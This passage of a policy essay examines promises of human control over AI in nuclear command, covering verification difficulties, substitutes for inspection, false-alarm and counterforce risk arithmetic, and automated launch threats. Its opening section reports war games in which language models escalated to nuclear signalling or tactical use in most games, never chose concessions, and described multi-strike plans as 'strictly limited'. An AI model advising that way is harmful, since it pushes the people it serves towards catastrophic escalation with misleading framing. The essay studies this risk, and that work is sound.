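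The study became known for the figure of 95 per cent, which Payne uses for two different counts. One is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as alerts, threats and demonstrations. The other is the share in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield targets. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports the signalling figure. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports the weapons figure and gives the count, 20 of 21 games. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond signalling.

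The count of nuclear weapon use may be too high. Payne scored each action on a scale up to 1,000, with tactical use starting at 450 and a threat of strategic attack at 850, and he seems to have counted every action scored 450 or more as nuclear use. If so, the count includes any side that went straight to the threat without firing a nuclear weapon. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action and the accident rule raised it to all-out war.

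For a leader with six minutes, the effect of deadlines matters more than the 95 per cent. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight games with a deadline, and its median peak on the scale rose from 175 to 900. A defence ministry that had tested it only in exercises without deadlines could have thought it a cautious adviser. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 described a plan for multiple tactical nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited", and an accident then turned the plan into all-out war. None of the three models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. A program with the same tendency might rank such options last or leave them out.

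The games were artificial in ways that probably encouraged escalation. Payne's instructions described one leader as unpredictable, and some scenarios warned that an opportunity might not come again. He acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios that contained them. The games had no human players, so they cannot show that people would have been more restrained. Payne does cite a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. The games also provide no evidence about automation bias, because they included no person who could refuse a model's advice. The developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

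Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. His results bear on whether such models should advise the people who make them. Of the clauses in the four texts, only the one shared by the working paper and the Seoul Blueprint clearly covers that advice.

### Why satellites cannot count software

Nuclear arms control has mostly dealt with objects that other countries can see. Kimball proposes that the five nuclear-weapon states freeze their long-range launchers at current numbers: fewer than 800 each for the United States and Russia, an estimated 550 for China including empty silos, and about 96 for Britain and France together. He thinks governments could check such a freeze largely from a distance. Satellites can detect a country digging silos, building submarines and testing missiles.

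Software leaves no such traces. A server that ranks strike options looks the same as one that orders spare parts, and an update can change its purpose overnight. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that inspections inside a command centre would not help much. Inspectors would have to see the code running on each machine, and a government determined to cheat could easily disguise what the code was for. The essay concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable", and that governments should not rely on one to reduce threats to stability.

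Machine learning adds another difficulty. People generally cannot interpret the numbers that make up a trained model, so even an honest government could not explain the model's behaviour by handing over a copy. Inspectors would have to test it with realistic attack data. The tests would reveal what the country's sensors can detect and perhaps how to fool them, which no nuclear-armed state would want a rival to learn.

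Even perfect knowledge of the code would not settle the second example, because it depends on how officers behave. Inspectors would also need to know whether those officers have other sources of information, how much time they get, and what happens to their careers if they reject an alert that turns out to be genuine.

### Substitutes for inspection

Since nobody can verify these promises in the way that inspectors verified missile numbers, analysts and governments have proposed several partial substitutes.

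**Published doctrine** is the check that resolution 80/23 calls for. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already committed in their 2022 paper to transparency about nuclear policy and doctrine, and had encouraged other states to do the same. Parliaments and other governments can ask specific questions about a published rule, but it is still a government's account of itself, and the accounts published so far give little detail. In its 2026 report, Russia calls its reliance on human judgement "an immutable constant" despite technological progress but does not say which steps people carry out. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission. Two months later the Trump administration promised a human in the loop "in all cases". Both statements can be true, but the administration has not published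 an explanation of how.

**Fail-safe reviews** let people outside the nuclear forces examine the real systems for weaknesses, including the risk of a false alert that everybody believes. Berghofer says semi-independent reviewers with access to classified information carried out both American reviews, because Congress wanted an impartial process. Britain has a secretive defence ministry group that appears to monitor the deterrent's vulnerabilities, and Berghofer suggests the government could describe the group's work publicly. French officials tend to avoid the term "fail-safe" because they regard their arrangements as specific to France.

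A good review could show whether officers ever reject the computer's alerts, which no foreign inspector could find out. But foreign governments would have to trust a review whose findings they could not read. Outsiders would also find it hard to believe that a review was independent in a country whose legislature cannot compel the armed forces to cooperate. Berghofer doubts that Russia or China would necessarily follow a Western example.

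**Exchanges on testing** would let governments compare methods without giving each other access to their systems. Saltini proposed that officials discuss keeping human control while experts outside government work on practical ways to assure it. She also suggested scoring AI models by risk, so that states could agree on which ones to keep out of nuclear command. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a standing group of government experts. Such a group could ask, for example, whether a country tests its warning officers with false alerts and what share of those alerts the officers catch. A government could lie, or refuse to answer because a low score would show an enemy where to attack. It might still learn from the others' methods, even if they misreported their results.

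**One-way data links**, or data diodes, are devices that physically allow information to pass in only one direction. Pravda.Ru, relaying the South China Morning Post shortly before the Shenzhen summit, listed them among the safeguards that experts had proposed. Intelligence data would reach a command centre only through such a link and a human operator. A link that points towards the command centre prevents anyone there from altering the intelligence network, but it still carries the software's output towards the people and machines that launch missiles, so the operator is the real barrier. Kimball's version puts the separation in a more useful place by physically disconnecting AI for early warning from launch authority.

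A cable would be easier to inspect than a neural network. But inspecting one link would show little about the rest of the building, where a second cable might bypass it. The separation also would not help a president whose only account of the attack came from the software.

**Hardware that requires two people** is the simplest of these measures, and versions of it are long established. The Pravda.Ru report mentions mechanical "two-key" systems. A government could demonstrate such a lock to foreign visitors without revealing targets or codes. Putting these locks on every missile would make the third example impossible, because a countdown could not turn the keys. A government could still get around them with command rockets like those of the Soviet Perimeter system, which bypassed the crews. The locks would not prevent the first two examples, in which two careful officers would be carrying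 out a properly authorized order based on bad advice.

The substitutes are thus easiest to check at the last stage of a launch, where a person performs a physical act. Governments also disagree least about that stage. At the warning and advice stages the person makes a judgement, and only a domestic reviewer is likely to get close enough to assess it.

### What an unchecked promise can do

Defenders of the promises can fairly reply that a promise may change a government's behaviour even if no other government can check it. Officials write rules to match what their leaders have said in public, and engineers have to design systems that comply. In October 2024 the Biden White House issued a framework for using AI in national security. It prohibited agencies from using AI to remove a human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. The promise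 of 2022 had become an instruction to American agencies, which a procurement officer could cite to turn down a contractor. A later president can withdraw the instruction, but the public promise would draw attention to the withdrawal.

A government caught building an automatic launch system would also suffer more political damage if it had publicly promised to keep humans in control. Building such a system would take many engineers and officers, any of whom might tell a journalist or a legislator. In Britain, France or the United States, the leak would embarrass the government before its voters and allies, and opponents could quote its promise. Russian and Chinese leaders have less to fear from their press and legislatures, but they too would have to explain themselves to governments they had reassured.

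An unverified promise is weak when a government expects a real military advantage from breaking it. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and ran a huge secret weapons programme for most of the next two decades. The temptation to break a promise about the launch decision itself is probably small, because leaders, with the possible exception of North Korea's, have little wish to give up that power. The temptation is greater in early warning and planning, where faster software could bring an advantage and each side fears that the other is ahead.

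The promises are also vaguest in those two areas, so even an insider might not know whether the government had broken one. More specific wording would help, even without inspections. For instance, governments could promise that no AI alert will reach the leader until an analyst has seen the underlying data and confirmed the alert. Foreign governments could not check that promise either, but an analyst whose superiors skipped the step would know they had broken it.

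## Whether the promises protect smaller nuclear states or mainly the United States and China

A promise of human control limits only the government that makes it, so a smaller nuclear state depends on what its rivals have promised.

| Smaller state | Main nuclear-armed rival | What the rival has said about human control |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and France | Russia | A passage in its 2026 national report |
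| India | China | The Lima sentence, affirmed with the United States, and a 2025 white paper |
| Pakistan | India, with an arsenal of similar size | Statements at the UN and in Geneva |
| North Korea | United States | The 2022 clause and several later versions |
| Israel | None in its region | Not applicable |

The most detailed promise in the table therefore protects North Korea, which has made no promise of its own. Britain and France helped write that promise and have received only a vague one from Russia.

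A larger rival could harm a smaller nuclear state by launching on a false alarm, deliberately destroying its weapons, threatening it with an automatic launch, or settling the rules without it. Human control over launch decisions affects each danger differently.

### Launch on a false alarm

Human control helps most against a mistaken launch. How much it helps depends on how often warning systems give false alarms and how often a false alarm leads to a launch. Governments don't publish either rate, so the figures here are illustrative.

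If a country has one serious false alarm every ten years, and 1 in 100 such alarms leads to a mistaken launch, the yearly risk of a mistaken launch is 0.1 per cent. If 1 in 1,000 does, the yearly risk is 0.01 per cent. Over fifty years, these risks add up to about 5 per cent and 0.5 per cent respectively. One alarm a decade is a reasonable guess, given those of 1979, 1983 and 1995. There is little evidence on how often a false alarm would lead to a launch, because none has yet done so.

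A promise reduces the risk only if officers question the alerts. Suppose AI halves the rate of false alarms, from one every ten years to one every twenty, but officers trust it so much that the share of false alarms leading to a launch rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The yearly risk of a mistaken launch is then 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05 per cent, which is five times as high as before, even though the software improved and a person stayed in the loop. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects this kind of overconfidence early in a technology's life, when people believe it works better than it does. Later, users can come to distrust a system that has become reliable.

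For similar reasons, War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) proposes that governments set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch, modeled on civil nuclear safety. By 1986 the American regulator had a benchmark of fewer than one large radioactive release from a reactor accident per million years of reactor operation. Even the lower rate in the example, one mistaken launch in 10,000 years, is a hundred times that benchmark.

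Reactor engineers can estimate such risks partly because they have records of how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable records of how officers behave when they think missiles are on the way, so a figure for a command system would rest largely on exercises. Planners could still use the method privately, since they would see from it that an officer who always agrees with the software adds no safety.

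The United States and Russia pose most of the danger of a launch on a false alarm, because they have nearly all the weapons on high alert. Britain and France have too few warheads to disarm Russia, so a Russian leader who saw an apparent British launch could wait for more evidence. But Russian plans for a war with the United States probably include targets in Britain and France. Soot from burning cities could also ruin harvests in countries that had no part in the war. Preventing a mistaken American or Russian launch therefore also protects people in countries such as Britain and India.

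India gets less reassurance from China. China has few warheads deployed, which limits how many it could launch within minutes. But its new warning system would make a faster response possible, and the Lima sentence does not cover how alarms are checked.

### A deliberate strike on the arsenal

A counterforce strike is meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent can use them. The United States already plans such strikes on targets including other countries' land-based missiles, missile submarines, heavy bombers, nuclear bases and command systems, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Optimal Deterrence*. These are the most numerous targets, so they largely determine how many warheads American planners think they need.

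A completely successful strike is nearly impossible today. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that an attacker doesn't know where all the opposing launchers and submarines are, and lacks missiles precise and fast enough to destroy the silos before the defender can launch. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI-based intelligence could make warheads, missiles and submarines much easier to locate, and that autonomous weapons could quickly disable command posts.

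If a larger rival attacks a state that has 100 warheads and destroys each one with a probability of 0.95, an average of 100 × 0.05 = 5 warheads survive. The table shows how the result changes with the attacker's accuracy, assuming that each warhead's survival is independent of the others.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number surviving | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20 | Less than one in a billion |
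| 0.95 | 5 | 0.6 per cent |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37 per cent |

Five surviving warheads might be enough to deter an attack, since they could destroy several cities. But a submarine carries many warheads, which would all be lost if it were sunk. If the 100 warheads were on two submarines, and the attacker had the same 0.95 chance of sinking each, an average of five warheads would still survive, but the chance that none survived would be about 90 per cent. Britain normally has one missile submarine on patrol, so a rival that could find it would have overcome most of the difficulty of disarming Britain.

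Two former American officials disagreed about how soon that could happen. On ChinaTalk, Chris McGuire said that planners can't bet on hiding such large vessels even for the next five to ten years, while Pranay Vaddi didn't think detection on this scale was close. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI will have limited ability to give one country total dominance if nuclear-armed states keep a secure second strike, meaning the ability to retaliate after an attack. A state with a hundred warheads would find that condition hard to meet.

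The larger rival could carry out such a strike without breaking any promise of human control, because a president would choose to strike and officers would launch the missiles. In the example, about five warheads would therefore survive with or without the promise. AI could help find the targets, though the 2022 clause would require people to control its use.

Vaddi described a less clear case, perhaps thirty years away. A president approves one option for destroying China's nuclear forces, and autonomous weapons already in the region then hit their targets without a separate approval for each. The Lima sentence would permit this, but the 2022 clause might not, because it also covers carrying out the decision. Neither text would apply if the weapons were conventional, and Vaddi thought that conventional drones waiting near mobile missile launchers could hit some of the targets that planners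 now reserve for nuclear weapons.

He also said that in calmer times countries might agree not to put one another's missile submarines at risk, which would address the danger directly. But he doubted that the United States would give up the ability to find its rivals' submarines. It wants its rivals to have secure second strikes in peacetime, but would want to be able to attack their nuclear forces if a nuclear war began.

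Governments have mostly responded to greater threats by building more weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) links Russia's modernization programme and its nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine to decisions by Britain, France and the United States to enlarge their arsenals.

### An automated threat

It is hard to make a believable threat of nuclear attack against a nuclear-armed country, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. One way to make the threat more believable is to give up control, as a driver playing chicken might by throwing the steering wheel out of the car. A computer programmed to launch would do so regardless of the prospect of retaliation.

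Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on people in Britain in *Delegating Destruction* (2026). In their scenario, Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, people keep control of the launch, while in the other, Russia's AI would launch automatically if its warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft.

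Participants estimated how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed Putin's line, and said whether Britain should join NATO in crossing it. The researchers ran the experiment three times.

| | First public survey | Second public survey | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Design | Each person read one version | Each person read one version | Each MP read both, in random order |
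| Expected Russian nuclear use if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39 per cent in both versions |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower with automation | No significant difference | About 9 points lower with automation |
| Expected accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

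In the first survey, 20 per cent of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of the others. Between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing it, depending on the version. The automated threat did not make people significantly more fearful of Russia or more willing to raise military spending. The researchers had expected automation to harm the threatening state more in the long run, and thought that fear of Russia might already have been too high to rise much further.

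Oddly, automation made the MPs less willing to cross the line but no more convinced that Russia would use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, and backed away from the worst outcome. The MPs may also have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters if the threat was unprecedented.

The evidence that automated threats make people back down is weaker than the evidence that the public finds them believable. It comes from the MPs and from the first survey, whose wording stressed that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. The researchers removed that wording from the later surveys because a real system might include an override, and the effect on the public was no longer significant. The MPs read both versions and may have reacted to the contrast between them, although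 the researchers cite studies that support this kind of design. Answering a questionnaire about a fictional war is also very different from facing a real one.

The scenario also left out the hardest part of making an automated threat, which is getting the other side to believe it. Participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on, but leaders in a real crisis would have to guess. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) acknowledges that a government would have reason to bluff, since it could gain the advantage without running the risk, and that it would be very unlikely to show anyone its source code. The paper calls the 9 to 13 point changes in attitude "meaningful but modest".

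A promise is easier to check for this danger than for the other three. An automated threat works only if the other side hears about it, so a government that had promised human control would have to announce that it had broken its promise. Even a bluff would publicly contradict the promise.

Russia had not pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear launches when Schwartz and Horowitz wrote their paper. Its 2026 national report came closer to such a pledge, so an automated threat would contradict Russia's own words. A leader who had just invaded a NATO country would probably not worry much about that. A promise of human control also would not prevent ordinary nuclear threats, which the MPs found just as believable as automated ones.

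Schwartz and Horowitz want governments to declare in advance that they will penalize any country they find building an automated launch system, for example with sanctions. They also propose a legally binding ban that each party would write into its domestic law. The ban would help Britain in their scenario only if Russia joined it, or if enough other countries joined that Moscow would face greater consequences for making an automated threat.

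### Who writes the rules

A rival's promise does not give a smaller state a say in what the promise means. China and the United States agreed on the Lima sentence without India, which has good reason to care whether China's commitment covers early warning. The dialogue announced in Shenzhen is for three countries.

Every country at the United Nations had a vote on Mexico's resolution. Pakistan abstained. According to RSIS, it argued that the resolution ignored risks from AI outside nuclear command and overlooked differences in how states manage their command systems and what they disclose about them.

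The second objection is right that a small arsenal is at a disadvantage. The United States has hundreds of command systems and can describe its launch procedure in public without much danger. A country with only a few command posts might, by doing the same, show an enemy what to destroy first. A rule that every nuclear-armed state must publish its arrangements would therefore harm Pakistan more than the United States, even if both complied fully.

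India wants disarmament to proceed step by step within a universal and non-discriminatory framework, according to News India Times. That position would be hard to reconcile with a standard on human control that the five nuclear-weapon states wrote for themselves and then offered to everyone else.

Britain and France are better placed than the other four smaller nuclear states because they helped write a clause that dozens of states have endorsed and that accommodates Britain's known fallback arrangements. A rule that the United States and Russia wrote to suit their own forces might not have accommodated those arrangements.

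Britain and France have limited influence, though. In Lima, the United States accepted a narrower sentence than the one it shared with its allies. If the new American dialogue with China produces a more detailed text, Britain and France can ask that it cover the information given to leaders as well as the final decision, but they won't be part of the talks.

### Who gains most

Smaller states gain something from promises between the United States and China, even if those two countries make them only for their own sake. In the false-alarm example, a tenfold cut in mistaken launches benefits every country on the target list, including those that promised nothing. Neither Britain nor India could achieve that cut by improving its own procedures.

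The opposing argument starts from the claim that the United States gives up little by making the promise. McGuire said on ChinaTalk that leaving the first decision to the president means a very stressful few minutes, but that the American system is well prepared for this, and even for an attack that kills the leadership. American commanders also expect their people to follow a launch order. He concluded that automating the decision would add substantial risk for minimal benefit. The United States could therefore reassure other countries by promising not to do something it did not want to do, while keeping its plans for counterforce strikes.

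China's gains are more mixed. It has a larger arsenal than India, and the Lima sentence does not limit how it could use that advantage. But its arsenal is weaker than that of the United States, and the promise does little for its security because it allows American counterforce planning to continue. China has relied on new weapons instead. The Atlantic Council cites American projections of about 1,000 operational Chinese warheads by 2030 and possibly 1,500 by 2035, up from roughly 200 in 2020, and sees the build-up partly as an effort to help the force survive an attack. The promise may suit China better as its arsenal grows, because a country confident that it can retaliate has less use for an automatic launch system.

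Horowitz argues that the surer nuclear-armed states are of their second strike, the less likely they are to adopt AI in ways that make escalation at machine speed more likely. If he is right, the countries with the largest and best-protected forces give up the least by accepting a ban on automatic launch. Schwartz and Horowitz expect states that fear decapitation, as the Soviet Union did, to be the most tempted to automate. They add that a state that fears rapid defeat in a conventional war might also automate its nuclear command. Pakistan and North Korea both face opponents with stronger conventional forces.

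Drawing on Saltini's research, ORF finds that public discussion in the United States, China and Russia shows interest in using AI for targeting. All three therefore have reason to agree on who gives the launch order but leave AI targeting out of the agreement. ORF sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command soon, but argues that India must make its command network more resilient to preserve its ability to retaliate against China or Pakistan.

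On this evidence, the existing promises benefit the United States most. They also benefit smaller states, but mainly by reducing the chance of an accident, and they do little to reduce the danger that has led governments to build more weapons. The promises favour China in its rivalry with India, but much less in its rivalry with the United States.

### Predelegation instead of a machine

A ban on automatic launch need not hurt weaker states. A government that fears an attack will kill its leaders can use predelegation, authorizing officers in advance to launch, which all the joint promises permit. Automation would help only if the state still had missiles but nobody to order their use, and predelegation works in that case too.

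But officers have to be loyal, and the leaders most afraid of decapitation may also trust their officers least. McGuire thought Russia had automated part of its system because its leaders did not trust their people to use the weapons. Kim Jong Un may share that distrust.

Predelegation also adds people who could launch by mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that a government gives ten commanders this authority and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of launching wrongly. The combined risk is about 0.1 per cent a year, the same as the worse case in the false-alarm example. A carefully tested machine might, in theory, have a lower risk, and none of the promises requires a government to compare the two.

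An officer might also refuse to launch. That makes an accident less likely but retaliation less certain, so a leader who wants to frighten an enemy may see the officer's conscience as a weakness. Schwartz and Horowitz treat predelegation as one of several ways to make a threat more believable, but point out that someone must still choose to launch. Their public surveys suggest that removing that person makes the threat more believable, although the MPs did not find it so.

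The United States has submarines that would probably survive a first strike, and crews it trusts, so it gives up little by ruling out an automatic launch. If North Korea made the same promise, it would have to rely on officers Kim may not trust or accept a less certain threat of retaliation. Pakistan accepted the principle of human control in Seoul despite its fears of a stronger neighbour, so a weaker state can decide that the promise is worthwhile. Kim has less reason to accept it while the United States plans to destroy North Korean missiles on the ground and offers no limit on such strikes in return.
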